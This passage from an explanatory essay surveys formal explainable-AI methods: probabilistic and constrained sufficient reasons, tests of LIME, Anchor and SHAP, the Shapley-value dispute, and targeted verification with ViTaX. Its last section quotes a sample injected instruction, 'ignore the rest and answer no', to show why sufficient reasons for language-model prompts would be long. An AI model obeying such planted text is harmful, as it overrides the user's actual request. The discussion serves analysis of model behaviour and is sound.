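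The same happens in the admissions classifier. Suppose an applicant has work experience and a good GPA but has applied before and failed the exam. If we fix only the work experience, the classifier admits five of the eight possible completions, or 63%. If we also fix that the applicant has applied before, the share falls to two of four, or 50%.

As a result, the procedure that removes one value at a time can stop before it reaches a minimal reason. Suppose that δ is 0.60 and a decision holds for 60% of completions if we fix both A and B, for 55% if we fix only one of them, and for 65% if we fix neither. The procedure can't remove A or B alone, so it keeps both, although removing them together would work. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) showed that finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for decision trees. The same task takes polynomial time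 for ordinary reasons.

The problem is easier for linear models, for which Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, under the uniform distribution, fixing the values that help the decision most gives a smallest probabilistic reason. Their algorithm uses sampling to estimate how many of these values are needed. It draws its target probability at random from a narrow range around δ, because the estimates are unreliable only when the true probability is very close to the target.

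The running time is polynomial, but they write that 500 features already take a lot of computation at moderate precision. Their argument also fails if some features are more likely to be present than others. A heavily weighted feature may almost always have a favourable value, and then fixing it adds little. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm exists for such distributions.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that averaging over all instances makes the problem much easier. They look for a set of features such that two random inputs with the same values for those features get the same decision with an average probability of at least δ. Adding a feature never lowers this average. In the admissions classifier, with all applicants equally likely, the average is 53% with no features fixed and 66% with work experience fixed.

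This means that removing features one at a time does lead to a minimal set. If the distribution is a finite dataset, the procedure takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks and forests. But the result describes which features usually determine the classifier's decisions, and doesn't explain why it rejected a particular applicant.

### Which distribution?

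The uniform distribution is convenient but rarely describes real people. Subercaseaux and colleagues write that if a bank gives a rejected customer a reason with δ = 0.95, then 95% of applicants with the same profile would also be rejected. But their algorithm uses the uniform distribution, so the 95% is a share of possible combinations of values, and the share of actual applicants could be much higher or lower.

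Using a dataset instead creates a different problem. If nobody else in the data has exactly the customer's income, fixing the income leaves only the customer's own record. The decision then holds with 100% probability, so the income counts as a complete explanation even if the classifier ignores it.

A realistic distribution can also hide a model's mistakes. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a classifier that is supposed to recognise boats but actually recognises water. If every boat in the data is on water, random completions that keep the boat's pixels fixed also contain water, so the decision stays the same. The boat then looks like the reason, and the classifier seems to work correctly. A distribution that ignores the connection between boats and water would reveal the error, because the decision would be stable only when the water was fixed.

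The same objection applies to constraints. If we add the constraint that boats are always on water, the solver can't find the counterexample of a boat on land. This is a strong argument against always preferring realistic inputs, especially when an explanation is meant to reveal whether a model has learned the wrong thing.

### Considering only nearby inputs

The distance-restricted reasons used for neural networks avoid choosing a distribution, but they don't cover inputs further away.

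Suppose we consider only inputs to the admissions classifier that differ in at most one feature from the applicant with four positive values. No single change would reverse the decision to admit this applicant, so the reason is the empty set. This is correct, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it that work experience and a good GPA were enough. If we allow two changes, the reasons are again WG, WFE and FEG.

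Inputs within a small distance can also be unrealistic. Changing only this applicant's exam result gives a failed exam and a good GPA, which the constraint above ruled out. Restricting the distance doesn't make finding a smallest reason easier in the worst case, either. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding a smallest distance-restricted reason for a ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as it is for ordinary reasons.

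### When the exceptions matter most

The table compares the approaches for the applicant with four positive values.

| Inputs that the guarantee covers | Reasons | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| all | WG, WFE, FEG | reasons may be long because of impossible inputs |
| those in which a failed exam implies a poor GPA | WG, FG, WFE | an input may violate the constraint |
| at least 60% of completions, all equally likely | W, G, FE | the exceptions may be the cases that matter |
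| those that differ in at most one feature | the empty set | the reason doesn't apply to most other people |

A defender of the original definition could reply that a guarantee is most valuable for rare inputs, since ordinary testing already covers common ones. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random. In the model with 1,000 features, anyone looking for an exception to the one-feature reason can keep the first feature and remove all the others. Similarly, the three white pixels that guaranteed a "0" led to fooling images only because the guarantee covered images that look nothing like handwriting.

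This reply is convincing for security and for finding flaws in a model, but less so for an applicant who wants to understand a rejection, because the model's decision to admit a person who could not exist has no bearing on their case. A constraint is usually the best fix for explaining a rejection, since it keeps an exact guarantee and makes explicit which inputs are excluded. A probabilistic reason is useful when exact reasons are too long to read and an occasional exception does no harm.

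Constraints that hold by construction are safe to assume, because no input can violate them. Others are riskier. Even if drugs A and B should never be prescribed together, a doctor might prescribe both by mistake, and the decision may matter most for that patient. The software can check each input and refer any that violates the constraint to a person. The classifier then decides only inputs that satisfy the constraint, so the shorter reasons hold for every decision it makes.

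## What do these explanations show about a model, and what do they leave out?

Most people who want to explain a model's decisions use faster methods that don't prove anything. Exact reasons make it possible to check how often these methods give wrong explanations.

### Three popular approximations

LIME samples inputs around the instance, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, as *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) describes. The features with the largest weights are the explanation.

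Anchor, LIME's successor, looks for a short rule that the instance satisfies and that nearly always leads to the same decision. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the idea, defines a rule's precision as the expected share, among inputs that satisfy the rule, that get this decision. Anchor estimates this by sampling.

SHAP gives each feature a score instead of selecting a set. The score is based on the Shapley value, a formula from 1950s game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others vary. With n features, the score of feature i is the sum, over all sets S that don't contain i, of

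|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

To calculate the SHAP score of feature i, we reveal the instance's values one at a time and average, over all possible orders, how much the expected output changes when we reveal feature i. Finding exact scores usually requires too much computation, so the SHAP program estimates them.

### Checking LIME and Anchor on boosted trees

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested LIME and Anchor on boosted trees for five datasets, using 50 trees of depth 3 per class. For each explanation, a solver searched for an input that shared the listed values but got a different class. If it found one, the explanation was too short. If not, the program checked whether any listed value was unnecessary, which would make the explanation too long. LIME requires the user to set the number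 of features to list, so the researchers set it to the length of an exact reason.

| Dataset | Too short, LIME | Too short, Anchor | Too long, LIME | Too long, Anchor | Correct, LIME | Correct, Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| lending (bad loans) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| recidivism (reoffending) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
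| compas (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 20.6% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| german (credit risk) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 14.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Both methods did best on the lending dataset, where exact reasons had only 1.4 features on average. On the german dataset, exact reasons averaged 9.0 of the 21 features, while Anchor's explanations averaged 2.2.

A small model from the same paper shows how an explanation can go wrong. The model sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one test per tree, and chooses the class with the highest score.

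| Class | Feature tested | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| mammal | milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model correctly classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor's explanation is that the animal has no hair, teeth or fins and produces no milk. But a toad in the dataset has the same four values, and the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail and isn't venomous. The model doesn't test for hair or teeth, so half of the explanation is about features that can't affect its decisions.

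The researchers' program can also repair a faulty explanation from Anchor. It runs the usual deletion procedure but starts with the features that aren't on Anchor's list, so it tends to keep the ones Anchor chose. For the pit viper, it returns "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". On average, repairs took less than half a second on four of the datasets and about 8 seconds on german.

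### Counting the exceptions

An explanation fails this test if there is even one strange counterexample among billions of inputs, although Anchor's formal definition allows exceptions. But *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes Anchor's developers, who describe an anchor as a rule for which changes to the other features "do not matter". Someone who takes that literally will expect a sufficient reason.

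A fairer test is to count the exceptions and compare the result with the precision Anchor reports. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this in 2019 for binarized neural networks on three of the same datasets, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They translated each network and rule into a logical formula and used a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy it. For 300 instances per dataset, Anchor reported an average precision above 0.99. The table shows the average difference between the reported precision and the counted precision.

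| Dataset | All inputs | Only inputs near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the adult dataset, a typical rule therefore held for roughly 65% of the inputs it covered, instead of 99%. The last column includes only inputs that differ from the instance in at most half of the features outside the rule. Anchor is meant to work well on these inputs, but large gaps remained.

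These counts treat every combination of values as equally likely, but Anchor's precision depends on the distribution it samples from, so part of the gap may come from unrealistic inputs. Even so, the result shows that "99% precision" doesn't necessarily hold across all inputs that satisfy the rule.

The approximations did better in a test on naive Bayes classifiers. Marques-Silva and colleagues listed all the sufficient reasons for each decision and found which features occurred in them most often. The features that Anchor and SHAP selected usually overlapped well with these frequent features, but for more than 2,000 instances Anchor's explanation contained none of them. So the approximations can often identify influential features even when they fail to identify a sufficient set.

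### Can Shapley values mislead?

SHAP isn't designed to return a sufficient set, so the same tests don't apply to it. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) instead ask whether SHAP's scores treat the right features as important. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that an irrelevant feature should never rank above a relevant one.

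The revised version of 2024, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives an example in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The features are whether the student is an honours student, whether they come from an urban household, and whether they study humanities, arts or sciences. The model predicts

- 1 activity for every honours student;
- 7 for other arts students from urban households, and 4 for those from elsewhere;
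- 0 for everyone else.

For an urban honours student in the sciences, the prediction is 1. The only sufficient reason is that she is an honours student, and only changing this can change the prediction. To calculate the SHAP scores, we need the average prediction for each set of known values:

| Known values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 1.42 |
| urban | 1.67 |
| sciences | 0.50 |
| urban and sciences | 0.50 |
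| honours, with or without the others | 1.00 |

The three values can be revealed in six orders. In two of them, honours comes first and lowers the average by 0.42. In one, it comes just after urban and lowers the average by 0.67. In the other three, it comes after sciences and raises the average by 0.50. These changes cancel out exactly, so honours gets a score of 0 and appears to have no importance, even though it is the only feature that determines the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the other scores as 0.083 for urban and −0.5 for sciences.

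The scores also depend on students who have little in common with her. If the model predicted 3 and 2 activities for the other arts students instead of 7 and 4, honours would get the highest score, 0.28, even though the model's predictions for honours students would stay the same.

Such cases may be rare. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one instance. But this happens for only about 10% of all instances, and an irrelevant feature has the highest score for only 0.16%. Most of these functions are also ones that no one would ever train. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem occurs for functions with any number of variables, but doesn't show how common it is in practice. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023)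 argues that someone should identify the kinds of classifier for which the scores are guaranteed not to mislead.

In a 2025 paper, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik acknowledge the criticism of SHAP but point out that the method has contributed to discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues, who quote the paper, answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour. That is true, but a score that sometimes misranks features can still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, as long as someone tests them afterwards.

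A better defence is that SHAP answers a different question. Consider the first-time applicant with work experience whom the university rejected because of a failed exam and a poor GPA. If we count admission as 1 and rejection as 0 and treat all sixteen possible applicants as equally likely, the SHAP scores are:

| Value | SHAP score | In a sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|
| poor GPA | −0.34 | yes |
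| failed exam | −0.26 | yes |
| work experience | +0.16 | no |
| first-time applicant | +0.07 | no |

By the critics' definition, work experience is irrelevant and its score should be zero. But the positive score correctly shows that work experience counted in the applicant's favour, which the sufficient reason doesn't show. A non-zero score for an irrelevant feature is therefore not an error in itself. The zero for the honours student is harder to defend, because people read it as "no influence". Marques-Silva and Huang quote earlier work on Shapley values that encouraged this reading by stating that the scores would reflect any effect a feature has.

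The dispute is also more about what Shapley's formula is applied to than about the formula itself. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which comes from research on databases, describes SHAP as the Shapley value of one particular game whose players are the features. The critics now accept the formula too, but replace the average output with a new v(S), which is 1 if S is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. The honours student's scores are then 1 for honours and 0 for the other two features, while the rejected applicant's poor GPA and failed exam get 0.5 each.

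*The Explanation Game* (2025) introduced a program called nuSHAP that estimates these corrected scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its top five features with SHAP's on eleven datasets, scoring agreement from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 on iris, 0.37 on adult and 0.00 on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which overstates the result for small datasets such as iris. The program checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. If no other input in the sample shares a feature's exact value, that value counts as sufficient on its own, even if the model ignores the feature.

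### What a sufficient reason proves

It is easy to read more into a sufficient reason than it proves.

A reason doesn't describe how the model reached the decision. The repaired reason for the pit viper leaves out venom, the only feature the reptile tree tests. The reason is still sufficient because its six values give the other six classes their lowest scores, so reptile has the highest score even without venom. For the actual pit viper, venom raised the reptile score from −0.0445 to 0.0290. Someone repairing or retraining the model would need to know this, but would have to look inside the model to find it.

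A reason also does not show what the model does with other inputs. The two versions of the college's model both predict one activity for every honours student, and the only reason in both is that the student is an honours student. Collecting the reasons for a thousand honours students would not reveal that the versions disagree about arts students.

A sufficient reason for a prediction also need not be a cause of the outcome. The college's model always predicts one activity for honours students, but joining the honours programme may have no effect on how many activities a student takes up. The model could have learned the pattern from data in which honours students already had less free time before they joined. Similarly, a contrastive explanation shows which changes to the input would change the prediction, but those changes may not affect the actual outcome.

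Finally, a reason can be valid even when the decision is wrong. A newt is an amphibian, but it has a tail, so the animal model gives "amphibian" its lowest score and classifies the newt as a reptile. The tail, the backbone, the number of legs and the lack of feathers, milk and fins guarantee this mistake, just as they guarantee the correct answer for the pit viper. The proof that the reason is valid doesn't reveal the error, but a person who knows about animals can spot it because the same reason would fit many amphibians.

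### Who chooses the reason?

The pit viper's classification has a second sufficient reason. If we know that the snake is venomous, we no longer need to know that it has a tail, because the reptile score of 0.0290 is higher than any score the amphibian tree can give. Both reasons share the other five values. A reader who sees only one of the reasons will think that the feature it leaves out, venom or the tail, played no part.

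If a decision has two sufficient reasons, one can show both. But some forests had hundreds of reasons per decision, so someone has to choose which to show. Often the choice is arbitrary and depends on the order in which a program tests the features. It can also be deliberate. For example, the procedure for repairing Anchor's explanations can be steered towards preferred features by testing the others first.

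A university could use the same trick to avoid embarrassing explanations. Robin, one of the applicants in Darwiche and Hirth's example, had five sufficient reasons for admission, three of which included a rich hometown. If the university tried to discard the hometown first, it would always give Robin one of the other two. That explanation would be correct but would hide that the classifier favours applicants from rich hometowns. The trick fails if the decision itself is biased, because every reason then contains a protected feature.

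An outside auditor should therefore ask for the complete reason, or at least choose the order of the features. Corrected SHAP scores can summarise all the reasons without favouring one. For the pit viper, the scores are 0.19 for each of the five shared values and 0.02 for each of the tail and the venom. But they don't show that at least one of the tail and the venom is needed, so they can't replace the reasons.

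### Short is not the same as understandable

Researchers usually judge how understandable an explanation is by its length. *Nothing Else Matters* uses a rule's length as a proxy for the effort of reading it. Ignatiev and colleagues consider their exact reasons for boosted trees quite good for interpretability because the reasons contained 15–50% of the features on average. Létoffé and colleagues compare only the top five features, reasoning that people can't take in many at once.

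Length is easy to measure, but none of these comparisons tested whether readers understood the explanations. A direct test would show people some reasons and ask them to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. The test would need to include inputs that the reasons don't cover, because someone who reads that "everyone with a failed exam and a poor GPA is rejected" may wrongly conclude that everyone else is admitted.

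The meaning of the features matters at least as much as their number. An applicant can understand "failed the exam" without knowing anything about the classifier. A single white pixel means nothing until one sees where it is in the image, and people can only make sense of a reason with 500 pixels by viewing it as a picture. They tend to see shapes in it, such as the arrow on a traffic sign. But the proof applies only when those pixels have exactly those values, so it doesn't establish that the network recognises arrows in other positions or sizes.

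Even a very short reason over pixels can be hard to interpret. The three white pixels were enough to guarantee a "0", but this weakness in the model became obvious only when the researchers built images around them. For images, a few such counterexamples may help a reader more than the reason itself.

### Asking about one particular class

A reason can also be long because it has to rule out every other class, including ones the user doesn't care about. For the pit viper, each of the six values in the repaired reason rules out a different class. If we only want to know why the model predicts "reptile" rather than "amphibian", either the tail or the venom is enough by itself.

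Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, developed a method called ViTaX for questions of this kind. Their example is a network that recognises a stop sign. The most similar alternative for the network is "no passing", but mistaking the sign for a 60 km/h speed limit would be far more dangerous. The user therefore names the speed limit as the target class, and ViTaX does the following:

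1. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a possible change from "stop" to the target.
2. It takes a group of pixels from the top of the ranking and lets them all vary by up to ε, while the rest of the image stays fixed.
3. A verifier calculates ranges for the scores. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for the target, the group is safe.
4. ViTaX tries a larger group if the last one was safe and a smaller one if it wasn't, until it finds the largest safe group.

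In an example with 16 features, the search ends with the top five. Each check roughly halves the remaining possibilities, so an image with thousands of pixels needs only about a dozen checks, instead of the thousands it would take to test each pixel separately.

ViTaX produces an "even if" statement, such as "even if these pixels change by ε, the network will not rank the speed limit above the stop sign". This is almost the reverse of a sufficient reason, because ViTaX lists features that may vary while the others stay fixed. It therefore doesn't show which part of the image is enough to rule out the speed limit.

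The guarantee is also narrower than some of the paper's wording suggests. Wang and colleagues write that the original classification persists, but their formal condition compares the original class only with the target class. The changed pixels could still turn the stop sign into "no passing". This is acceptable if the target is the only dangerous mistake, but someone has to choose the target, and the proof can't show whether they chose correctly.

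### How far this is from language models

The methods for neural networks are still far from working on large language models. The largest network that De Palma and colleagues explained has about 17 million parameters, and many language models are more than a thousand times larger. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, such as the multiplication of signals in attention layers.

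Even with faster verifiers, it isn't clear what a useful sufficient reason for a language model's answer would be. One could treat each word of a prompt as a feature and the model's yes-or-no answer as the decision. If a reason leaves 20 words free and each can be any of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to fill them in. Most are gibberish, but some contain an instruction such as "ignore the rest and answer no". A model that follows such instructions would switch from yes to no, so a sufficient reason for a yes would have to fix enough words to leave no room for one, which could mean nearly the whole prompt.

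Restricting the free words to plausible alternatives, such as synonyms, would avoid this, but the guarantee would then cover only those alternatives. If ten words had three options each, there would be 59,049 prompts, few enough to run the model on all of them. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, this would prove sufficiency within that set without access to the model's weights. With 30 such words there would be about 200 trillion prompts, and one would have to go back to sampling, as Anchor does, which gives an estimate instead of a proof.
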